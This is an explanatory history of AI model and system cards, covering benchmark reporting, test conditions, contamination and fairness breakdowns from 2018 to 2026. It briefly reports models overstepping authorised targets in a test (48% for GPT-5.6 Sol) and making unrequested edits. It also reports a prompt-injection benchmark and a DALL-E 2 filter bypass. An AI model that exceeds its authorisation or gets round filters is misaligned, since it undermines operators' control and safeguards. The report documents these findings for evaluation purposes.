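# What frontier model cards report: how the reporting of AI capabilities has changed since 2018, and what it leaves out

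## What model cards and system cards are, and how a test result gets into one

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a trained model to describe its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card covers a model together with its safeguards and deployment. Developers usually publish one or the other when they launch a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability currently available. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are frontier models in late 2026, but the leading models of 2024 no longer qualify.

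### Cards, technical reports and launch posts

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2018. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, summarises the usual contents: intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones, performance for different groups of people and in different settings, descriptions of the training and test data, and ethical caveats. A system card also covers the system around the model. OpenAI told the agency that a system's effects depend partly on things outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

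Two Anthropic products illustrate the difference. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks at a computer's command line, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, with a standard error of up to two points on each. Because the model is the same, only a description of the system around it can account for the gap.

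In practice, developers use the labels loosely. Anthropic's *Claude 3 model card* sat in the company's documentation next to a "Claude 3.7 system card", and a later menu on its developer site files documents titled "System Card" under the heading "Model cards". The AI Research Center points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described a product in which a router passed requests to a faster model or a reasoning model. A document's label is therefore a poor guide to its contents, and "card" alone can refer to either kind.

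A technical report and a launch post often come out around the same time. The technical report is a longer account of a model's training and capabilities, written mainly for researchers, but it can leave out technical details. NTIA noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. The launch post is the web announcement, written for customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price ($8 per million input tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes) and promises output up to 30% faster than before. Launch posts matter for the history of reporting because they often include benchmark results that the card lacks.

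The developer writes nearly all of a card and does most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. Outside testers contribute passages on varying terms. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, the independent evaluator METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own findings, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording. METR discloses this arrangement, and the agreement was unpaid. Still, such a passage is a text both parties could accept, which is weaker than an auditor's independent opinion.

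It is less clear who the readers are. Organisations that wrote to NTIA variously named prospective users, trained experts and regulators, and a group of Berkeley researchers objected that long cards were not serving users or affected people. The Fable 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long. To address this problem, Anthropic (2026) summarises each card in plain language on a separate Transparency Hub and refers readers to the card for the capability benchmarks.

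### What a model accepts, what it produces, and what anyone has tested

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. Readers can easily mistake a claim about a model's inputs for a claim about its outputs, or take either as evidence of a test.

Anthropic lists the inputs of Claude Opus 5.5 as text, "including voice dictation", and images. It lists the outputs as text, including diagrams and other text-based artifacts, so the model does not produce photographs. Anthropic probably counts dictation as text because other software transcribes the speech before the model receives it. If so, a user can talk to the model without the model processing any sound.

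Neither list tells a reader how well the model handles anything. That requires tests, and the modalities tested may differ from those listed. The multimodal part of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has four benchmarks, on charts, mechanical parts, computer screens and PDF documents. The card lists no capability tests for speech, so readers can't tell from it whether dictation works well or badly.

A row in a table can also mislead about a model's outputs. In BenchCAD, the test on mechanical parts, Fable 5.1 receives several rendered views of a part and writes program code. The grading software runs the code and measures how much the resulting solid overlaps with the original, so the score is for a three-dimensional shape even though the model produced only text.

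### Benchmarks, scores and the conditions of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects that are difficult even for specialists. One set of runs can produce several scores, depending on the rule. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer through 108 long tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% when partly finished tasks earn credit and 41.7% when a task counts only if every checkpoint is right. Both scores are correct, but someone who wants to hand over a job without supervising it needs the lower one.

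The evaluation settings for a test are the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers. Anthropic's standard practice for Fable 5.1 was to run the model at maximum reasoning effort and average the scores over five trials. More effort usually raises the score, but on FrontierCode, a test of software changes, the score peaked at medium effort. Anthropic found that at higher effort the model made more small edits that nobody had asked for, and the benchmark's grader counts any edit outside the task's scope as a failure.

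A harness is the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, while the Claude models ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Strictly speaking, the table compares pairs of model and harness. Anthropic believes the choice of harness matters less in this version of the benchmark than in earlier ones.

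A score also depends on the grader. On DRACO, a test of long research answers, another language model grades the answers. The DRACO paper found that changing the grader could move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking. Anthropic used a different grader from the paper's and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with the published ones.

A benchmark can stop being useful even when it is run with the right settings. One cause is saturation, when leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer separate them or show much improvement in their successors. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, describes FrontierMath Tier 4 (98%), ARC-AGI-3 (99.9%) and the cybersecurity test ExploitBench (100%) as saturated.

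Contamination means that test answers were in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. ArXivMath takes its questions from new mathematics papers to avoid this. But its June 2026 edition draws on papers from that month, which is also the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published a score of 91.33% for Mythos and acknowledged that it had not checked for overlap with the training data. A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model review the transcripts, and marked answers wrong when it confirmed that the model had looked them up.

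### Ability, danger and behaviour

Most of the benchmarks above are ordinary capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something useful. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether it could give serious help with harm, and the result affects which safeguards the developer must put in place. The developer usually sets a threshold beforehand. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by the threshold they inform, High or Critical, and lists "additional informational assessments" separately.

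A dangerous-capability evaluation may test much the same skill as other capability evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) puts genomics and medicinal chemistry under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations" and several tests of predicting how proteins and viruses function under "Preparedness Evaluations". A drug researcher might want a model that does well on all of them. An evaluation counts as a dangerous-capability one because of the question it is meant to answer, and a high score on it is a reason for caution.

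Tests of behaviour measure what a model does when it could do otherwise, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, admits a mistake or stays within its instructions. In one test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Labs categorise some tests differently. Anthropic reports HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, under capabilities, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports it in a health section between the sections on robustness and hallucinations.

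### One invented result, from test to table

Suppose that a company called Northmoor has a new model, Heron 2, and that an outside group has published TimetableBench: ten photographs of railway timetables, with one question about each. (Real benchmarks are larger. Ten keeps the arithmetic short.)

Northmoor's staff put each question to Heron 2 four times, without tools. It answers four of the ten questions correctly every time, another four on two of the four attempts, and the last two never. That is 24 correct answers in 40 attempts, so its average score for a single attempt, which developers call pass@1, is 60%. If the staff instead count a question as solved when any of the four attempts succeeds, the score is 80%. Then they give the same model a tool for cropping and enlarging the photographs and repeat the test. It now answers nine questions correctly every time and one never, which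 raises its pass@1 to 90%, or 36 correct answers in 40 attempts.

Averaging a model's results over several attempts, as Anthropic does with five trials, makes the score less noisy without raising it. Taking the best of several attempts does raise the score, and suits cases where one success is enough, such as attacks, because an attacker can try again. On a benchmark of instructions hidden in web pages and emails, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases against Claude Haiku 5.5, down from 83.2% against Haiku 4.5.

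Tools change a model's score by different amounts on different tests, so no fixed correction can convert a score without tools into one with them. Anthropic found that tools raised Fable 5.1's score from 42.6% to 86.2% on Chartography, a chart-reading test, and from 60.9% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. On GDP.pdf, a test with long professional documents, the score fell from 85.4% to 85.1%.

Back at Northmoor, the staff read through the failures and discover that the one question Heron 2 never answers, even with tools, has an illegible photograph. They drop it. This is ordinary hygiene: Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench because the original programs themselves failed too many of the tests, and had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in a physics benchmark. For Heron 2 it turns 90% into 100%. The staff retest their older model in the same way and copy a competitor's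 figure from the competitor's own card. The row that Northmoor publishes looks like this:

| Benchmark | Heron 2 | Heron 1 | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimetableBench | 100% | 75% | 70% |

Every figure in it is true, but the competitor's developer tested without tools and on all ten questions. Under those conditions, Heron 2 scored 60%. Readers see Heron 2 leading by 30 points, although it trails by ten when both models are tested the same way. A footnote giving the settings would correct most of this misunderstanding, and good cards include such notes. For example, Anthropic states under its Chartography results that the GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from the benchmark's creator and from a run without tools.

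Some products pass flagged requests to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, evaluated Fable 5.1, other Claude models wrote about 4% of the output. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for the earlier Fable 5, one of which included the substitute model's answers. Which set is right depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model or the product.

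### What to test, what to publish, and where

Northmoor chose to run TimetableBench, to publish the result, and to put it in the card rather than the launch post. The same three choices shape every card, but an outsider sees only their combined outcome. If a result is missing from a card, the test may not have been run, the result may have been poor, or it may be on another page. NTIA complained in 2024 that differences between documents made it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

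The choice of document is the easiest to check. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and computer-use results in the launch post. The first nine sections of the model's system card deal mostly with safety, robustness, health, alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has about forty pages of capability results, and the launch post for its predecessor, Fable 5, refers readers to the system card for Anthropic's full set of safety and capability tests. Anyone who compared only the cards would wrongly conclude that OpenAI pays far less attention to mathematics than Anthropic does.

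In the comparisons that follow, an ability is therefore "routinely reported" if most of the labs compared give a result for it in their latest card or launch post. A benchmark that only one lab reports does not count, however prominent it is, and neither does a result that appears only in a research paper.

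## 2018 to 2022: from fairness documentation to cards for language models

Model cards began as one- or two-page documents about models that did a single job. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), after several commercial systems turned out to work much worse for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later research showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. What documentation existed gave buyers little warning of this.

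The template has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled it in for two real models, one of which detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What the developer writes there | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Uses and users in mind, and uses ruled out | Cartoon smiles on photos, describing images to blind people; unsuitable for judging emotion |
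| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Error measures and decision thresholds | Four error rates, at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reason for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | As much detail as the developer can give | Training portion of CelebA |
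| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Charts by gender, age and both, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, safeguards | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | Only two genders; no labels for skin type |

### For whom a model fails

Quantitative analyses set the proposal apart from an ordinary data sheet. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each relevant group, such as women or older people, and for combinations, such as older women. Their argument for combinations comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made well known. The company had many white female secretaries and many Black male factory workers, but it hired no Black women for either kind of job. Its hiring figures for women and for Black people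 each looked fine, so the judges reasoned that it could not be discriminating against Black women.

Overall error rates can hide a failure in the same way. At the chosen threshold, all four of the smile detector's error rates were between 4% and 14%, which seems tolerable for software that adds cartoon smiles. But the false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for any other group. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed a larger share of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training on pictures of older men and warned against using the model on a diverse audience in its current form.

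Their other example was the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Here the groups were the people a comment mentions. The testers inserted different identity terms into template sentences to produce toxic and harmless sentences about every group. They then calculated a "pinned AUC" for each term. Plain AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Pinned AUC is the same measure calculated on one group's comments mixed with comments about all groups. If the model gives high scores to harmless sentences merely because they contain the word "gay", those sentences outrank toxic ones from the general mix, and the pinned AUC for "gay" drops.

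The card showed that version 1 of the classifier did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some of its users had already noticed, and that version 5 was much more even across terms. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a reason to issue a new card with every release. They also cautioned that the test's synthetic sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

Neither card lists the model's skills, and neither needed to, since it is obvious what a smile detector does. But a buyer can't tell from a demonstration or a single accuracy figure whose smiles it misses. The intended readers included people affected by a system, who might use its card to understand it and seek a remedy.

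Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they suggested outside audits and adversarial testing as complements. They also allowed companies to keep training data private, and the toxicity card listed its data as "proprietary".

### Short cards for models with many uses

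A language model doesn't fit this form easily. It continues whatever text a user supplies, so one model can summarise, translate and answer questions, with varying success. Choosing which groups to compare is also much harder. A test of a smile detector compares groups of people shown in the photographs, but a test of a language model could compare the people who write the prompts, the people the output describes, or speakers of different dialects.

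OpenAI published a card for GPT-2 in 2019. The card named AI researchers and practitioners as the main intended users, in a passage reproduced in *gpt2 medium*, a page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It listed writing assistance, creative writing and entertainment as likely secondary uses. In warnings quoted in Hugging Face's *Add model card*, OpenAI said it did not support any use that requires the generated text to be true, and advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the relevant biases.

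The card did include a fairness result. OpenAI probed for gender, racial and religious bias and found no statistically significant difference between the versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (weights). A deployer could infer that choosing the other size would not remove the bias, but could not tell how large the bias was. Readers had to turn to the GPT-2 research paper for capability results, where OpenAI reported records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets.

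In the GPT-3 card of September 2020, OpenAI also described the model's performance in general terms and left the scores to the paper, which covered more than two dozen datasets. OpenAI was more specific about limitations, noting, for instance, that GPT-3 worked best in English and could produce stereotyped or prejudiced content.

Other labs put the card inside the paper. DeepMind's 2021 paper on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, reports results on 152 tasks and has a model card in an appendix that uses Mitchell and colleagues' headings. The card lists the types of measure DeepMind used, including question-answering accuracy and the toxicity of generated text, but its summary of results is about toxicity and stereotypes. Under the heading for intersectional results, DeepMind said it had not investigated them. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, also has a card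 at the back. The card describes the architecture, hardware, training data and permitted uses, and refers readers to the body of the paper for the scores. There, Google reported that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks when each model was given only a few examples of the task.

The number of skills tested grew quickly in these years, but almost none of that growth appeared in the cards. Someone who read only the four cards would have learned a fair amount about misuse and bias but very little about what the models could do. One likely reason is that skills came with ready-made benchmarks, while developers had to design a new breakdown by group for each use. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2018 that datasets suitable for such breakdowns were not yet common.

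The intended readership also changed. In *Model Cards*, its own account of the format, Google now describes cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers", though it still expects regulators and end users to find something useful in them as a secondary benefit. Many of the 2018 fields remain, and recent cards for generative models add a fuller assessment of risks and safeguards.

### Where the term "system card" came from

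Three groups used the term in early 2022, for three rather different documents.

Meta published a prototype system card that February for the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. Several models contribute to that ranking, so a card for any one of them would not explain why a particular post appears first. Meta wrote the system card for Instagram users. It is closer to a product explanation than a test report, and describes step by step how the software gathers and orders posts.

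The academic version of the system card was a scorecard for a formal audit, so an organisation could do badly on it, which is hard to imagine with Meta's. AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared* credits it to Gursoy and Kakadiaris, whose 2022 proposal concerned software that helps to make decisions about people, for example by predicting reoffending or credit risk. Its 56 criteria covered the data, the model, the code and the system as a whole.

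OpenAI published its version in April 2022 with DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI cited both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and it examined the safeguards as well as the model. Testers noticed that a user could get around the filter's block on requests for blood by asking for a "pool of red liquid". The document still covered fairness, reporting that the prompt "lawyer" produced mostly white-looking men and "nurse" mostly women. But OpenAI described these patterns with examples, whereas "Model Cards for Model Reporting" had proposed reporting error rates for each group.

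OpenAI's meaning is the one that lasted, and AI Usage Cards credits the company's later cards, starting with GPT-4's, with making the label popular. The developer writes the document about its own product, as Meta did, and mostly covers risk, as an audit would, but no auditor is involved.

### What most developers filled in

The leading labs account for a tiny share of all model cards. Hugging Face gives developers a template when they upload a model but does not require them to complete it. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 32,111 cards from the platform and checked which of the standard sections had any content. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often left the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation empty.

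Mitchell and colleagues cared most about two of those three. A developer who has just trained a model can write down how it was done in minutes, whereas an evaluation takes data, time and computing power, and may turn up something embarrassing. The count is also generous, since it treats a section with one vague sentence as filled in.

Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads of those models rose moderately. This gives some support to the 2018 argument that developers would have an incentive to document their models, although a download doesn't show that anyone read about the model's limits.

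Competition seems to have rewarded providers more for having a card than for completing one. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) gives the common explanation that cards spread because developers choosing between similar models needed reliable information on performance and limitations, and passed over providers who didn't offer it. If that were the full explanation, evaluation and limitations should have been among the fullest sections of cards on Hugging Face, but they weren't.

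### The original form in 2026

François and colleagues wrote about the detection of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a field that had no model cards. Platforms find known CSAM by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of verified images. For new images they depend on classifiers, fewer than five of which are commercially available. Some makers train their classifier on confirmed abuse material. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view. According to François and colleagues, a safety engineer usually can't find out which kind a vendor is selling, let alone its error rates. No vendor wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures without competitors' figures for comparison.

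OpenAI (2026) went first, publishing a model card for its CSAM image classifier on 16 November. Its sections would have been familiar in 2018: architecture, data, intended uses, performance by demographic group and known limitations. The most important result is in the demographic section. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, a difference that an overall detection rate would have hidden.

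Mitchell co-wrote that article, which calls the card a great step forward but treats the gap as a serious failure that OpenAI should investigate and fix. Some of the writers have an interest in the matter. Mitchell and François had publicly called for such cards in April, and François is the founding president of ROOST, which makes free safety software and was a partner in the classifier's launch. Still, they praise the disclosure, and the figures they single out are the least flattering to OpenAI. They also point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers have published nothing comparable.

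In the card, OpenAI also explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half the images in the test set are abusive, about 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and the platform needs far more human reviewers than it would expect from the test.

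OpenAI therefore also tested the new classifier on user uploads. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct.

A safety team can act on nearly all of this. It can lower the threshold at which the software flags an image, accept more false alarms, and plan its reviewers' hours to handle them. It also knows not to rely on the tool for images of the youngest children, where performance is weaker, or for video, which OpenAI has not tested. ROOST's review software, Coop, now has model card fields beside every outside detection tool that a team connects to it, but they stay blank if the tool's maker has published nothing.

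## 2023 to 2024: a shared set of text tests, then images, sound and video

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a long report that has many test scores but almost nothing on how the company built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives competition and safety as the reasons for leaving out details such as the architecture and training data, both of which Google had described in its 2022 paper on PaLM. The report does explain how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but the chart shows each model's computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much computing any of them took.

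Google also withheld technical details that December. The model card at the back of *Gemini* (2023), its report on the Gemini 1.0 models, lists both the computing requirements and the model statistics as "Not reported". Both companies published many scores, but even the best of those scores is no guide to what a model can do in late 2026.

### GPT-4's exam results

The first results table in the GPT-4 report has 34 rows, most of them for exams written for people, including the bar exam for US lawyers, university entrance tests, school exams and three levels of sommelier theory. OpenAI simulated the conditions and scoring of each exam, then estimated where GPT-4 would have ranked among human candidates. It also found some of the exam questions in the training data, so it calculated a second score for each exam without those questions and published the lower score.

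GPT-4's score on the bar exam, 298 out of 400, became famous. OpenAI put it at around the 90th percentile, up from around the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The table also includes poor results. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school, the same as GPT-3.5. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles from the site LeetCode, and its rating in Codeforces programming contests was below the 5th percentile.

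A percentile depends on who else sat the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, notes that OpenAI documents most of its percentiles but cites no source for the bar exam. The closest match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

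Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, Martínez then estimated GPT-4's rank in two narrower groups. The estimates put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers, and between the 45th and 48th among those who passed. On the essay half alone, it would have beaten only about 15% of those who passed.

The researchers who first calculated the score reject Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a VnExpress article on the dispute. But Martínez seems to be right about the comparison group. Nearly all practising lawyers have passed the exam, so ranking the model among people who mostly failed it a few months earlier overstates how well the model did. The score itself is better supported, at least in part. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice half but had doubts about how the original researchers graded the essays.

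### Four tests that almost every lab ran

OpenAI's second table covers seven academic benchmarks. Three of them, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, became the core of nearly every comparison for the next year or so, along with MATH, which is not in the table.

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, biology and history, at levels up to professional exams. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MATH contains problems from competitions for middle- and high-school pupils, sorted into five levels of difficulty. In HumanEval, the model writes a short Python function from a description, and software runs the code to check whether it works.

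These tests were convenient. Software could grade all four, and a lab could copy a rival's published score into its own table without touching the rival's model. Anthropic announced Claude 2 in July 2023 with a rise from 56.0% to 71.2% on HumanEval and from 85.2% to 88.0% on GSM8K. By December, Google could set Gemini Ultra, the largest of its new models, beside a whole row of competitors:

| Benchmark | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Inflection-2 | Grok 1 | Llama 2 |
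|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (five examples, except as noted below) | 83.7% | 86.4% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 92.0% | 88.0% | 81.4% | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| MATH | 53.2% | 52.9% | – | 34.8% | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 44.5% | 63.2% | 29.9% |

The full table has nine rows, and its empty cells are the best evidence that a standard set had formed. Grok 1, from Elon Musk's new company xAI, has scores on only these four benchmarks. Inflection-2, from another start-up, has the same four and one more, and Meta's Llama 2 has the four and two more. Claude 2 has all of the four except MATH. For translation, by contrast, the only competitor's score is GPT-4's, which Google measured itself.

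The habit lasted into 2024. In the abstract of its Claude 3 card that March, Anthropic named MMLU and GPQA, a newer test of graduate-level science questions. Three months later, in an addendum on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic called its selection, which included MMLU, GPQA and HumanEval, "industry-standard benchmarks". All of the original four tests have since become too easy for frontier models.

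Developers ran the shared tests under different conditions. On MMLU, Claude 2 wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the other models in the table did not. The differences are larger on GSM8K. Gemini Ultra answered each problem 32 times, and its most common answer counted. Claude 2 was given no worked examples, GPT-4 was given five, and Inflection-2 was given eight. OpenAI had also included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, which it disclosed in a footnote. Gemini Ultra's 2.4-point lead means very little given these differences.

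HumanEval's tasks had been public since 2021, so models could have seen the answers in training. Google therefore also wrote a new set of tasks, Natural2Code, and kept it off the web. Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 7.4 points on HumanEval and by 1.0 on Natural2Code. The difference may be due to leaked answers, or to the use of different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's HumanEval score came from the base model, before the later stages of training, while Google ran Natural2Code on the version that OpenAI was selling in November 2023.

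A Google experiment showed that even slight contamination can change which model scores higher. It used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Gemini Ultra scored 87.8%, well below the 95.3% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Google then trained Ultra for another hundred steps, a trivial amount, on web pages from which HellaSwag's creators had taken their practice questions. Ultra's score rose to 96.0%, while Google measured GPT-4 at 92.3%, with both models now given one worked example instead of ten.

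Google published the lower score for Ultra. It also dropped the LAMBADA test after finding leaked data, and OpenAI had dropped BIG-bench for the same reason.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4 on MMLU

Google's headline claim was that Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. Ultra scored 90.04%, and the MMLU paper had estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

In the usual setting, called 5-shot, the model sees five solved questions and then answers a new one. Ultra scored 83.7% that way. Google reached 90.04% with its own method, "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought", in which the model answers each question 32 times and writes out its reasoning each time. The majority answer counts if enough of the 32 answers agree; otherwise, the method uses the answer the model gives without written reasoning.

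Suppose that "enough" means 60%. On one question, 24 of the 32 attempts (75%) end in B, so the final answer is B. On the next, 12 attempts end in A, 11 in C and 9 in D. A has the most votes but less than 38% of them, so the software ignores the vote and uses the model's direct answer, which might well be C. Google reasoned that when a model's attempts contradict one another, reasoning step by step may hurt accuracy more than it helps. It chose the cut-off separately for each model, using questions set aside for that purpose.

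Google reported results for both models in four settings, two of them in an appendix:

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4, by 0.2 points |
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) | GPT-4, by 2.7 |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4, by about 2.3 |
| Majority of 32, or the direct answer when too few agree | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 |

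GPT-4 is ahead in three settings, although the first is practically a tie. Gemini Ultra leads only in the setting Google devised, by almost the same margin as it trails with five examples. The extra answers alone don't explain that lead. Moving from a direct answer to a vote of 32 raised Ultra's score by one point, and the rule for ignoring the vote raised it by another five. The rule added almost nothing to GPT-4's score, which had already risen with the vote.

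In Google's defence, it ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, tuned the cut-off for it, and printed the 5-shot scores below the winning ones. The method is also a legitimate way to find out how much a model can do with more computing, though people who used a chatbot in 2023 got a single answer rather than one chosen by a vote. But the claim about human experts depends entirely on this method, since Ultra scored about five or six points below the expert mark in the other three settings.

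Rivals could cite the other score. In March 2024, the comparison table for Claude 3 Opus listed Gemini Ultra at 83.7%, below GPT-4 at 86.4% and Opus at 86.8%, all with five examples in the prompt.

### Images

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published scores on image tests, although the launch post called image input a research preview that was "not publicly available". In OpenAI's table of results, as reproduced by the data-labelling company Labelbox, GPT-4 scored 77.2% on VQAv2, a 2017 set of questions about photographs, 78.5% on a test of reading charts and 88.4% on scanned documents. These appear to be the first image-test scores reported for a frontier model.

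The exam table in the technical report also gives early results for image input, because OpenAI ran the exams with and without the pictures. With the pictures, GPT-4's score on the quantitative part of the GRE rose from 157 to 163 out of 170, but its score on AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, fell from 36 to 30 out of 150.

Image input became available to the public in September 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (25 September 2023) says little about how well the model reads a chart. Most of its tests concern requests the model should refuse, such as naming a person in a photograph, which it declined to do more than 98% of the time. *OpenAI's GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors (2023)* confirms that academic tests and exams were reported in one document and safety in another.

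The system card does describe some failures that a score can't convey. Since March, OpenAI had been testing image input with Be My Eyes, a service for blind and low-vision people, and the trial had grown from about 200 users to 16,000. One user reported that the model had very confidently read out an item that wasn't on a menu, which is more useful for a blind person in a restaurant to know than the model's score of 88.4% on scanned documents. Specialists found that the model sometimes merged two neighbouring labels in a scientific diagram into a term that doesn't exist.

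In November 2023 a group of academics published MMMU, a set of college-level questions that each come with an image, such as a diagram or a painting. Within weeks, Google's Gemini report gave a score of 62.4% for Gemini Ultra, against 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images. The settings again differed, since Ultra's score used a majority vote over 32 answers to each question and GPT-4V's used a single answer. With one answer each, Ultra scored 59.4%, which cuts its lead from 5.6 points to 2.6. Google also reported that Ultra won in five of six disciplines, but on single answers it won in four, because GPT-4V did better in business as well as science.

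This time the setting changed the size of the lead but not the winner. MMMU also caught on quickly. Anthropic named it in the abstract of the model card for Claude 3, its first models to accept images. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum reports results on five vision benchmarks that Anthropic describes as standard.

### Video and sound

The GPT-4 launch table, as Labelbox gives it, included scores on two video tests before the Gemini report gave video a table of its own. GPT-4 scored 87.3% on one of them, TVQA, a 2018 set of questions about clips from television programmes. OpenAI had announced nothing about video, and GPT-4 accepted only text and images, so the model presumably worked from still frames.

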